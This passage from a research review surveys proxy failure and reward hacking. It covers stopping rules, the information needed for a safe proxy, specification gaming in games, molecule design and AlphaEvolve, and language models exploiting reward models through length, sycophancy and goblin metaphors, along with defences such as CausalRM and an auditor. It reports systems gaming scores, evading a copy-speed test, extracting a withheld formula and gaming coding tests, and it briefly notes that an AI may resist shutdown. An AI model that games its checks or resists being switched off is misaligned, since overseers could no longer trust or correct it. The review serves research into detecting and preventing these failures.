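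This gives a rule for stopping. Let θ be the largest plausible angle between the directions of M and G, and let φ be the angle between M's direction and the optimiser's path. M's gain per unit of distance is then cos φ times its steepest possible rate. The path is at an angle of at most φ + θ to G's direction, so G may fall once φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. Training should therefore stop when M's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the steepest rate. If θ is 30°, this threshold is half the steepest rate.

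The same reasoning works in Neth's example. The direction of x is 45° from that of x + y, and sin 45° is 0.71. From (2, 2), x rises at its full rate until the state reaches the boundary at (4, 2). Moving along the boundary would then raise x at only 0.24 of that rate, which is below 0.71, so the rule stops with G at 6. From (3, 3), the rate drops to 0.55 at the boundary, and the rule stops with G at 6.58. Continuing would have reduced G to 4.25 in both cases.

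Karwowski and colleagues tested the account in small simulated worlds, such as grids with randomly chosen rewards. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with another random one. G rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, though proxies that people design may do better or worse than these random ones. The stopping rule prevented every fall but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it is designed for the worst G within the angle θ. If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule may not protect G at all. Designers can estimate the angle from expert judgements, as they can the correlation r in the previous section.

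### Changing the proxy or stopping

Experts can add a missing attribute to M if they can name and measure it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose changing M as the world changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in G per unit of resources spent on it. At (2, 4) in Neth's example, x is four times as sensitive as y, so x is a good proxy there. At (3.32, 3.32), their sensitivities are equal, and increasing x any further lowers G. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the system converges on the best feasible state if people keep updating M to include the most and least sensitive attributes and the system leaves the others unchanged.

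Neth objects that this removes the reason for having a proxy. People would need to measure every attribute at some point and know how G responds to each. The system would also have to hold some attributes constant even though nobody can measure them. Neth also rejects the idea of requiring only that a system's choices be consistent with the axioms of decision theory, since a system can consistently pursue a harmful goal.

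Neth prefers what he calls "chill optimization", in which people build the best proxy they can, optimise it, and watch whether things are getting better or worse overall. When G starts to fall, they stop, look for a better proxy and start again. They only need to know whether G is rising or falling. In the example that began at (2, 2), they could stop near 6.

It can be hard to tell even whether optimisation is raising or lowering G, because harm may appear long after the optimisation that caused it, and G can fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster. Stopping can also be hard, since institutions may have legal reasons to continue and an AI system may resist being switched off. Neth nevertheless thinks it is easier to ensure that a system can be switched off than to find the right proxy for every state.

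### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards having fewer outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce the number of outages and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, risking a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew of them, but they could not list every such trick in advance.

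The theorem gives a minimum for I, the number of bits of information about the true reward that the proxy must carry:

I ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))].

Here v is a safety threshold, and an average true reward below it counts as a catastrophe. The threshold can be no higher than the best reward an agent could expect if it knew nothing about its environment or the designers' wishes. The number q is the average true reward that results when a capable agent maximises an arbitrary reward, plus half the standard deviation of that true reward. Marklund and colleagues expect q to be close to zero, because such an agent would rearrange the world for a purpose unrelated to anyone's wishes. An agent acting at random, by contrast, would mostly achieve nothing.

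The last number, p, measures how easily an agent can bring about a chosen outcome. Each outcome has a maximum probability, under the best policy for producing it, in each environment the agent might face. Averaging these maximums over the environments gives one value per outcome, and p is the largest of these values. If p is small, any single good outcome the designers describe will probably be unreachable, so the proxy must identify about 1/p good outcomes as alternatives.

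In a hypothetical case with v = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the expression in brackets is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or about half a gigabyte. If p is one half, the minimum is only 8 bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for the coding agent, perhaps terabytes to specify each of millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem alone does not imply those figures, which follow only if good outcomes are extraordinarily rare and each is very hard to reach.

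The proof also makes strong assumptions:

- The designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and the proxy scores outcomes without regard to the actions that led to them.
- The agent knows its environment and maximises the proxy perfectly.
- Which outcomes are good has no connection with which are reachable.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good tells the agent nothing about similar ones.

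The last assumption is the least realistic, since people who dislike one blackout will dislike most others. A second theorem relaxes it by grouping outcomes that have the same reward, and p then refers to reaching any outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may help little, but they assume that similar outcomes are reachable in the same environments. If an agent can usually reach at least one member of a good group, far fewer bits may be enough.

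But they also proved that, however few bits a proxy carries, some proxy of that size does better than uninformed behaviour if the agent optimises it gently enough. The proof limits optimisation with a KL penalty for moving away from uninformed policies, and requires that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. It does not establish how strong the penalty should be. The minimum number of bits also does not apply to a proxy that people keep correcting while the agent works.

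### Proxy failure in biology and society

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that the same process occurs well beyond machines, in cases ranging from school tests and academic metrics to addiction and animal signals such as the peacock's tail. The rats in the title are a counterpart to the cobras of colonial India. According to a University of Bonn account (2023), a city paid rat catchers for each tail, and people soon saw live rats without tails, presumably left to breed.

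John and colleagues conclude that using a proxy creates pressure that moves the measure away from its goal. This claim is weaker than the floor theorem, because other forces, which much of their work examines, can counter that pressure, so the measure need not become useless. The two are compatible, since the theorem describes where an optimiser ends up if nothing stops it.

*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, an earlier paper by John's co-author Braganza, says proxies also leave things out for lack of time. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate, but they have to accept or reject the paper before anyone can find out. A university that hires people based on their publications therefore cannot take replication fully into account.

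All these accounts assume that there is a goal the proxy can miss. Fernández-Dols (2024) questions this assumption in a reply to John and colleagues, arguing that goals such as good education are abstract and have several meanings, so no single measure can translate them. In his view, whether people call a proxy a success depends on their society's willingness to keep up the illusion that it has reached its goal. Neth's conditions partly avoid this objection because they do not require a precise value for G. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, which can have gaps. People who cannot agree on what education is for may still agree that a school that taught only test answers would be worse than the one they have.

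## What do search systems find in a flawed score, and what repaired it?

The boat-racing game CoastRunners gives players points for hitting targets along the course, but not for finishing the race ahead of the others, which human players care about most. When Amodei and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on this score in 2016, they assumed that a high score would mean good racing. Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

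Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward (a reward for steps towards a goal) that changed the best policy from racing to circling. Dharna and colleagues think the course also contributed, since the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or there had been no lagoon. To foresee the problem, a designer had to know the layout of the course and when the targets came back. Awarding points for each target only once would have removed the incentive to circle, but neither account reports a repair.

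### Rewards that keep paying

Agents also exploited a flawed reward in small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, where a separate agent controls each unit in an army. Samvelyan and colleagues wanted the agents to defeat the enemy army, and to guide learning they rewarded any damage to an enemy's health or shields. The shields of one race, the Protoss, regrow over time. The agents learned to let weakened Protoss units recover and then damage them again, which earned more reward than destroying them. Samvelyan's team patched the reward. To recognize the flaw, they had to know that shields regrow, which is familiar to anyone who plays the game.

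In 2024, Whidden wanted an agent to explore the world of Pokémon Red. The program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen, and gave the agent a reward whenever a new screen differed from all of them by more than a threshold. This got the agent out of the starting room, but it then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and walking characters kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold so that the animations no longer counted as new, and the agent explored the rest of the map. Choosing the new threshold required knowing that walking to a new place changes the screen more than a moving flower does.

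A team at OpenAI repaired a similar fault without changing the score. It was training agents to make tools in Minecraft and rewarded them for obtaining each item. An agent could click on a recipe and close the inventory at the right moment to make an item appear that it had not crafted and could not use, and the reward function still counted it. An agent first trained to imitate a wide range of human play learned this trick and never progressed to making a pickaxe. One trained to imitate only the first few minutes of human games did not. The researchers suspect this was because it could already craft properly, and real tools led to larger rewards later.

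### Faults in the task environment

Even a score that rewards the right outcome can fail if the simulator has a fault. In other StarCraft experiments, the researchers gave no partial rewards for damage. The agents' rewards rose steadily, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw the agents leaving the area where the simulator let them control their units. Outside that area, StarCraft's built-in program took over and fought competently. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer take over.

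Some task environments are learned models. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict what would happen next in the video game Doom, then trained a controller entirely inside these predictions. The controller was meant to survive in the real game, but it found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing and even made fireballs disappear as they formed. These movements led the network into situations unlike those in its training data, where its predictions were wrong. The controller could also read the network's internal memory, which gave it far more to exploit than a player sees on the screen. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the simulated game more random, which made tricks that relied on one exact prediction less reliable.

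Physical hardware has properties its designers never listed. Bird and Layzell (2002) used evolutionary search to configure a circuit that should have produced a steady 25 kHz signal. They rewarded any output, a frequency close to the target, and stability over a two-millisecond sampling period. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score without generating a stable signal of its own. It used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. Those waves were steady enough over two milliseconds to score well. The search could not have found this solution in a simulation of the circuit alone, because the simulation would not have included the radio waves.

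### A level generator that favoured one agent

Dennis and colleagues (2020) designed a training scheme called PAIRED to produce levels of suitable difficulty. It trains a level generator and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist. The generator's reward is

antagonist's score − protagonist's score.

The difference is zero on an impossible level, because both agents fail, and on a trivial level, because both succeed. The generator should therefore produce levels that are hard for the protagonist but that the antagonist can solve.

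The scheme failed on simulated robots. The generator could disturb a robot while it moved, for example by changing the resistance of a joint. It appeared to tell the two agents apart and apply much stronger forces to the protagonist. This widened the difference in scores without providing useful practice.

Dharna and colleagues did not establish how the generator told the two agents apart. They suggest that the agents may have come to move differently, so that a robot's current position revealed which agent was controlling it. The antagonist might even have learned to return to positions that the generator recognised. If this is right, fixing the disturbances before either agent starts would prevent the generator from using position to treat the agents differently, but Dharna and colleagues report no such test.

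### Penalised logP

In molecule design, a program proposes molecules, another program scores them, and the first learns to propose molecules with higher scores. Chemists want a molecule that works as a drug, is safe and can be made. A common test score was penalised logP:

penalised logP = logP − synthesis penalty − ring penalty.

Chemists find logP by letting a substance spread between octanol, an oily liquid, and water. LogP is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the substance's concentration in octanol to its concentration in water. A drug needs some affinity for oil to pass through cell membranes, but too much makes it dissolve poorly in the body's fluids. The synthesis penalty estimates how hard the molecule is to make, and the ring penalty applies to rings of more than six atoms.

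The formula does not penalise a logP that is too high. Hydrocarbon chains mix with oil and not with water, and each extra CH₂ group adds roughly 0.5 to logP. Forty of them add about 20, whereas a common guideline for oral drugs is a logP of at most 5. The formula's penalties have little effect on a plain chain, because it has a simple structure and no rings. The best way to raise the score is therefore to design a long, waxy hydrocarbon chain. *Fairness Definitions and Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drug Discovery* (2026) names two well-known systems, GCPN and MolDQN, that used penalised logP as a reward, and warns that optimising strongly for such simple proxies leads to extreme and often unrealistic molecules.

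Carbon chains can also inflate docking scores, which estimate how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. According to *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a perspective on drug design, a generator may add long, flexible chains because the extra contact with the protein raises the score. These molecules are harder to make and pass through membranes less easily. Replacing logP with a score closer to the medical goal therefore does not necessarily remove the exploit.

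### What chemists' knowledge changed

A simple repair for logP is to reward a range instead of a maximum. *Molecular Design in Synthetically Accessible Chemical Space via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes its range from the Ghose filter, a set of limits that describe typical drugs. Once a molecule is inside the range, lengthening its chain does not raise the reward. The paper also sets a range for molecular weight, from 180 to 600, and restricts its search to molecules that chemists could plausibly make. As the number of goals rose from two to four, its system's success rate fell gradually while MolDQN's collapsed. The two systems differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from restricting the search.

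Other repairs came from looking at what generators produced. Early systems proposed molecules with unstable groups of atoms that would quickly break apart in the body. *Deep learning for molecular design* (2019), a review, lists six things a good reward should ensure: diversity, novelty, stability, ease of synthesis, the desired properties, and "non-triviality", meaning that a molecule should not be a degenerate way of maximising the reward. The last criterion describes the failure without giving a program a way to detect it.

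Renz and colleagues (2019) catalogued failures in two kinds of test. In the first, a generator must produce valid, novel molecules that resemble a training set. A trivial program that inserts one carbon atom into a known molecule scored better than many elaborate generators. In the second, a generator searches for molecules with the highest activity, as predicted by a trained model. They split the laboratory measurements in half and trained this model on one half and a control model on the other. As the search went on, the first model's score rose well above the control's. A second control, trained on the same half as the first model but with a different random seed, also lagged behind. Part of the apparent progress therefore came from quirks of one model and its data.

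### Staying where the predictions are reliable

Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, tried to keep the search within the range where its predictive models can be trusted. They looked for molecules that resist breakdown by the body, pass through membranes and block EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs target. A separate model predicted each of the three properties.

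Their test of reliability is how closely a new molecule resembles something the model has already seen. They describe each molecule by the small structural fragments it contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of fragments they share divided by the number found in either. For each property i, let sᵢ be the molecule's highest similarity to any molecule in that model's training data, and let ρᵢ be a minimum that it must reach. The reward is

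(v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × v₃^w₃)^(1/(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)) if sᵢ ≥ ρᵢ for every property, and 0 otherwise.

Here vᵢ is the desirability of the predicted value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the property's weight. With equal weights, a molecule with desirabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.71 if all three predictions are reliable enough. If even one similarity is below its minimum, the score is 0.

The minimums are hard to choose in advance. If they are too high, there may be no molecule that resembles the training data of all three models. If they are too low, the generator can exploit bad predictions. Yoshizawa and colleagues therefore wrote a program, DyRAMO, that searches for a good combination. It picks three minimums, runs the generator, and scores the combination by multiplying a measure of how strict the minimums are by the average reward of the best 10% of molecules. DyRAMO then uses Bayesian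 optimisation to pick the next combination based on the results so far.

Each of the three minimums had 80 options, giving 512,000 combinations, of which each search tried 40. The combined score reached about 0.38, while random choices scored between 0 and 0.2. The chosen minimums were 0.66 for activity against EGFR, 0.55 for resistance to breakdown and 0.43 for passing through membranes. Users can also prioritize one of the predictions. Prioritizing activity raised its average minimum from about 0.53 to 0.63.

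Without the reliability rule, the generator also found molecules with high predicted values, but they looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. Yoshizawa and colleagues had passed the examples they displayed through two standard chemists' filters, which evidently did not catch this failure. One filter applies the "rule of five", which limits properties such as weight and logP, and the other rejects molecules with structural patterns that are rare in a large public database. With the reliability rule, the best molecules were predicted to halve EGFR's function at concentrations below 10 nanomolar, and they contained a ring structure typical of known EGFR drugs.

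Yoshizawa and colleagues then removed the approved EGFR drugs from the models' training data, but the generator still produced one of them, gefitinib. In a harder test, they removed 777 molecules that were similar across the three datasets. The generator again produced known EGFR inhibitors absent from the data, including some that had shown high activity in earlier laboratory measurements.

These rediscoveries are better evidence than predicted values because laboratories had already tested the molecules, but the evidence is still indirect. Yoshizawa and colleagues describe removing the drugs from the predictors' data, but they do not mention removing them from the 224,153 molecules used to train the generator, so gefitinib may have been among those molecules. They also did not make or test any of the new molecules.

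Similarity is also only a proxy for reliability. Two nearly identical molecules sometimes have very different activity, which chemists call an activity cliff, and the rule would accept an unreliable prediction there. When Yoshizawa and colleagues raised the number of properties from 3 to 13, most of the minimums ended up low. Physics simulations could check molecules unlike the training data, but they are slow and do not cover every property. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* also recommends such independent checks and regular retraining on new laboratory results.

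### Loopholes in mathematical scores

A program that scores attempts at a mathematical problem can have loopholes, even though a mathematical goal is easier to state exactly than "a good drug". In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system from Google DeepMind, to 67 problems. A language model writes and modifies programs that search for a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of points. A scoring program runs them and measures the best object each one finds. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the scoring instead of solving the problem.

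In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, the goal was to find a function that made a certain integral as large as possible. The scoring program estimated the integral numerically, and AlphaEvolve could suggest any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular one that made the estimate badly wrong and earned impossibly high scores. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with a limited height and a fixed step width. That restriction had worked on related problems, but they did not go back and try it on this one.

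They did repair the score in another problem, which asked how few triangles a network of points joined by edges can contain, given the share of possible edges it has. The answer is a curve that plots the minimum density of triangles against the share of edges. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, each of which gave one point on or above the curve. The scoring program joined neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area under those lines.

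The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much of these bulges as possible, which made the area under its lines smaller than the true minimum. To repair the score, Georgiev and colleagues used the known fact that the curve never falls as the share of edges rises and never climbs with a slope of more than 3. From each point, they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve cannot rise above any of these lines, so the area beneath them all cannot be smaller than the true area. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

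One score covered too few cases. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and column of a grid. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a method that worked for grids of every size, but scored it only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those grids, but its results on other sizes were inconsistent.

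### Exact checking

Computers usually round numbers to a fixed number of digits, and a search can exploit the rounding. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues wrote a fast scoring program that was "leaky" because it used rounded numbers, and a slower but more reliable one that used exact fractions. In a related sphere-packing problem, they needed exact fractions and extra digits to get a usable score.

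In other problems they guarded against particular tricks:

| Goal | Possible trick | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Seven equal cylinders that all touch one another | Make cylinders almost parallel, so that rounding errors matter | Require every contact to lie within a cube with sides of 100 |
| Points that contain no convex polygon of a given size | Place points almost on top of one another or almost in a line | Give the worst possible score if two points are too close or three form too small a triangle |
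| A polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others | Move some corners very close together or very far apart | Fix the polygon's width and divide the error by the square of its shortest side |
| Points and lines that meet as often as possible | Count near misses as meetings | Allow only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes |

Guards can also exclude good answers. Some arrangements of points and lines are impossible with whole-number coordinates, so the last guard stops AlphaEvolve from finding them.

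A theorem can sometimes make exact scoring unnecessary. Georgiev and colleagues studied how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping. They scored arrangements by their total overlap, using rounded numbers. Once the overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, simple mathematical results showed that an arrangement with no overlap must exist nearby. In 11 dimensions, their method raised the best known number of spheres from 592 to 593.

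Georgiev and colleagues had no comparable check when another language model was part of the scoring. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write programs that could identify a hidden function, partly by putting simple questions to a cheap language model that knew it. The cheap model was told never to reveal the function, but AlphaEvolve's programs found ways of asking that made it repeat the formula. The team then limited the replies to "yes" or "no", which stopped the leak. But the cheap model often answered wrongly, so the programs were still less reliable than the team had hoped.

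### The effect of expert hints

Knowledge can also guide the search towards better solutions. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem was using it, and give several examples:

- **Difference bases.** The aim is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 up to n. The measure is the square of the set's size divided by n, and lower is better. Without help, AlphaEvolve could not beat the known value of 2.6571. After the team showed it code for a classical construction, Singer difference sets, it reached 2.6390.
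- **Points without isosceles triangles.** On a 64 by 64 grid, the best known set had 110 points. Researchers suspected that 112 were possible but had failed to find them in months of trying. The team told AlphaEvolve that the best sets were probably almost symmetrical, with most points near the edge, and it found 112 within days.
- **Nikodym sets.** These are sets in a finite grid of q² points, and smaller is better. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points proportional to q log q. When the team told it only that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, which is far more for large q, it soon found such sets.

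The Nikodym example is the closest to a controlled comparison, because the team reran the same experiment with one extra piece of information. The other examples compare different attempts, and Georgiev and colleagues do not report how often such hints fail.

An expert can also restrict the search too much. In the integral problem, the team made AlphaEvolve use a fixed list of transformations they had chosen, and later judged that this had held it back.

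### Whether patching converged

Some repairs solved the problem. Raising the novelty threshold was enough for the Pokémon agent. The corrected area score led AlphaEvolve to the right curve, because the new score could not fall below the true answer whatever networks AlphaEvolve proposed. Dharna and colleagues describe a fusion reactor in which a learned controller kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for a different purpose. This strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and the new controller worked without the strain.

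In other cases, new exploits followed the repair. Baker and colleagues (2020) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an unbounded space. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the space with walls and added a penalty for leaving it. The agents developed the play the researchers wanted, such as barricading rooms and using ramps to climb over walls, but they also exploited faults in the physics simulator. The simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, so seekers rode on top of boxes to get over the hiders' walls. Hiders used the new outer walls to get rid of ramps, by pushing the ramps through them at a particular angle.

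The two StarCraft exploits seem to form a similar sequence, but their order is uncertain because Dharna and colleagues describe it in two ways. They say in one place that the agents left the control area after the shield patch, and in another that the agents did so in the first experiments.

A search can also exploit a safeguard. Wilke and colleagues (2001) studied programs that copy themselves and evolve. They tried to block any mutation that sped up copying by testing each mutant in isolation and discarding the fast ones. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying during the test.

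A flawed score may seem sound only because no search has been strong enough to find an exploit. In the dungeon game NetHack, one standard task is to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with an added reward based on a language model's assessment of progress. The agent was scored as succeeding 40% of the time, far more than earlier systems, but it did so without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a creature called a yellow mold, which makes the player's character hallucinate and see nearby monsters as other characters. When one eventually looked like the Oracle, the scoring program counted the task as done. Earlier agents had not found this loophole.

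The same kinds of failure have persisted in molecule design. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of language-model systems for chemistry, warns of high-scoring molecules that are unstable, toxic, hard to make or outside the range where the predictor is reliable. It adds that poor results may also come from the choice of tools, the planning or a conversion between molecular formats, so designers may struggle to tell whether the score is at fault.

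Dharna and colleagues conclude that retraining a system after each new exploit cannot reliably prevent the next one. Their 26 cases support this but cannot show how often new exploits follow retraining, because they were chosen for being surprising, not for being representative of projects in general. None of these accounts gives the number of exploits found after each repair, so they do not show whether the exploits were running out.

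## How do language models exploit reward models and automatic graders?

Most of the graders in the previous section were hand-written formulas or simulators. Developers of language models also use learned graders, which are either reward models fitted to human preferences or other language models that act as judges. For code and mathematics, they often use programs such as unit tests, which run code and compare its output with the expected output.

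*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* explains that each kind of grader loses information in its own way. A reward model reduces many human values to a single number. An AI judge passes on its own blind spots and linguistic habits. A test program usually checks only the final result, so a correct guess with invented reasoning gets the same score as a sound solution.

### How length and flattery enter a reward model

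To fit a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between the two scores, r_A and r_B, into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training adjusts a reward model's scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a language model converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers and one added layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. The list carries information about length, tone and layout as well as content, and the added layer can use any of it.

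Suppose that people choose the longer of two answers 70% of the time when it is 100 words longer. A reward model that scores length alone fits these choices best by adding ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points per 100 words. If two answers differ by 500 words, this model gives the longer one 4.2 extra points and predicts that people would choose it 98.6% of the time, even if nobody ever compared answers with such a large difference in length. A language model trained on this score can raise it a lot by padding its answers.

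Reward models can also learn to favor formatting and flattery if raters tend to choose answers that have tidy headings or agree with their own opinions. A model is called sycophantic if it agrees with users at the expense of the truth. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured answer length and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. After reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model, its average answer grew from 142 to 341 tokens. In a separate experiment that tested whether the model kept to correct answers when a user disagreed, its rate of sycophancy rose from 34.1% to 67.6%.

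A reward model can also favour short answers. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics tests, the existing reward models gave clearly lower scores to longer solutions. Penalising length would have made this bias worse.

A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons poorly predicts such problems. Yang and colleagues tested an earlier design called InfoRM, which tries to discard information that is irrelevant to people's preferences. On held-out pairs of mathematical solutions, InfoRM picked the better one 66.1% of the time, almost as often as an ordinary reward model (67.9%). They then trained a language model against each. The language model solved 66.9% of the problems before training, 67.8% after training against the ordinary reward model, and only 48.0% after training against InfoRM, whose predicted reward had diverged far from the share of correct answers. Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation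 curves show the same kind of divergence.

### How a reward for playfulness favoured goblins

A spurious feature can be as narrow as a single word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, which spread through several versions of its models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI checked for the word only because a safety researcher had seen it a few times and asked for it to be included.

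A bigger rise came with GPT-5.4 and led OpenAI to the cause. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy, which was instructed to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI had trained the model with a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style. To audit this reward, the company compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward gave higher scores to the answers with these words. Creatures tended to appear in playful answers, so the model could get a higher reward by mentioning them.

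The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks supervised fine-tuning then reinforced the habit. In this kind of training, a model learns to imitate example answers, and developers often reuse a model's own answers as the examples. Answers with goblins got into these examples, and the next model learned to produce more. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

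OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training and mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions in Codex, its coding agent. The evidence for the feedback loop is indirect, because OpenAI reports no experiment that changed only the reward or only the examples.

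### Separating content from style

Once developers know about a spurious feature, they can design a reward model to reduce its influence. ODIN uses one scoring layer for quality and another for length, and separates them so that length has less effect on the quality score. In Beigi and colleagues' length experiment, training with ODIN produced answers of 192 tokens, compared with 341 for ordinary training.

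Causal reward models aim at a more general version of this. They treat the score as something that the content of an answer should cause and its style should not. The method of Yang and colleagues, CausalRM, works as follows:

1. A language model converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, as in an ordinary reward model.
2. An encoder turns this list into two shorter ones, one meant for content and the other for style.
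3. The scoring layer receives only the content list and learns from people's choices. A penalty limits how much information this list can carry.
4. A second scoring layer tries to predict people's choices from the style list. Whatever helps it, training changes the encoder in the opposite direction, so that the style list becomes useless for predicting preferences.
5. A decoder has to rebuild the original list from the two shorter ones, so the encoder cannot simply throw information away.

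To test CausalRM on a known shortcut, the team added the opening phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. If the additions were independent, a rule that looked only for the phrase, and guessed when both answers or neither had it, would have picked the preferred answer 80% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the ordinary reward model on unaltered data. On test data where the phrase was equally common in both kinds of answer, the ordinary model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points and CausalRM's by 1.7.

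CausalRM's scores also barely changed with the length of a mathematical solution. A language model trained against it solved 74.0% of the problems, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary reward model and 72.5% for the best alternative. In conversation, an AI judge, which may have its own biases, preferred the answers of a model trained against CausalRM 54.8% of the time and those of a model trained against the ordinary reward model 12.1% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

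Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from what should count. Their idea is that a good answer contains enough information to work out what the prompt asked for. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from an answer, using four answers to each prompt from different sources. The answers share a subject but differ in style, so the decoder learns to rely on the subject. Its reconstruction error, s, measures how badly an answer fits the prompt. The new reward model then learns a score close to

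ordinary score − k × s,

where k sets the weight of the correction.

The decoder ranked an original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the correction raised accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%. Lu and colleagues also compared long and short versions of the same answers. The ordinary reward model chose one length in about three-quarters of the pairs, while the corrected one chose each length close to half the time.

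Fit to the prompt is also an imperfect measure of an answer's quality. The decoder did no better than chance at distinguishing answers that people had preferred from ones they had rejected, and a false answer on the right subject can fit very well. A refusal to help with a harmful request fits badly, even though developers want the model to refuse. Lu and colleagues switch the correction off in extreme cases, but accuracy on safety questions still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, and from 83.2% to 79.1% in a smaller model.

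### Do developers have to name the spurious feature?

A common objection to causal reward models is that most of them need a list of the spurious features in advance. Such a list can omit features that few people would anticipate, such as goblins. Yang and colleagues raise this objection against earlier methods, including ODIN. Beigi and colleagues say that existing defences typically either need to know the features in advance or repair the reward model once and do not monitor for new exploits.

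CausalRM does not need a list, but its objective doesn't identify the right features either. If longer answers win more often in the training data, length helps to predict people's choices. Step 4 then pushes information about length out of the style list, and step 5 rewards the encoder for keeping it in the content list. The penalty in step 3 may discourage this, but it favours whatever predicts preferences most compactly, and that can be a shortcut. As in the theorem about rival causal stories, preference data alone cannot show whether people wanted length or something correlated with it. The good results on length and the stock phrase therefore don't guarantee that CausalRM handles other features well.

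Beigi and colleagues instead train a "hacker" model to look for exploits by writing answers that score highly on a fixed reward model, while an "auditor" learns to recognise these exploits from the reward model's internal numbers. When they later train the language model itself, they multiply each reward by a power of the auditor's confidence that the answer is genuine, so an answer that the auditor is sure is an exploit receives almost no reward.

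| Llama-3.1-8B | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Reward with auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Gaming of coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

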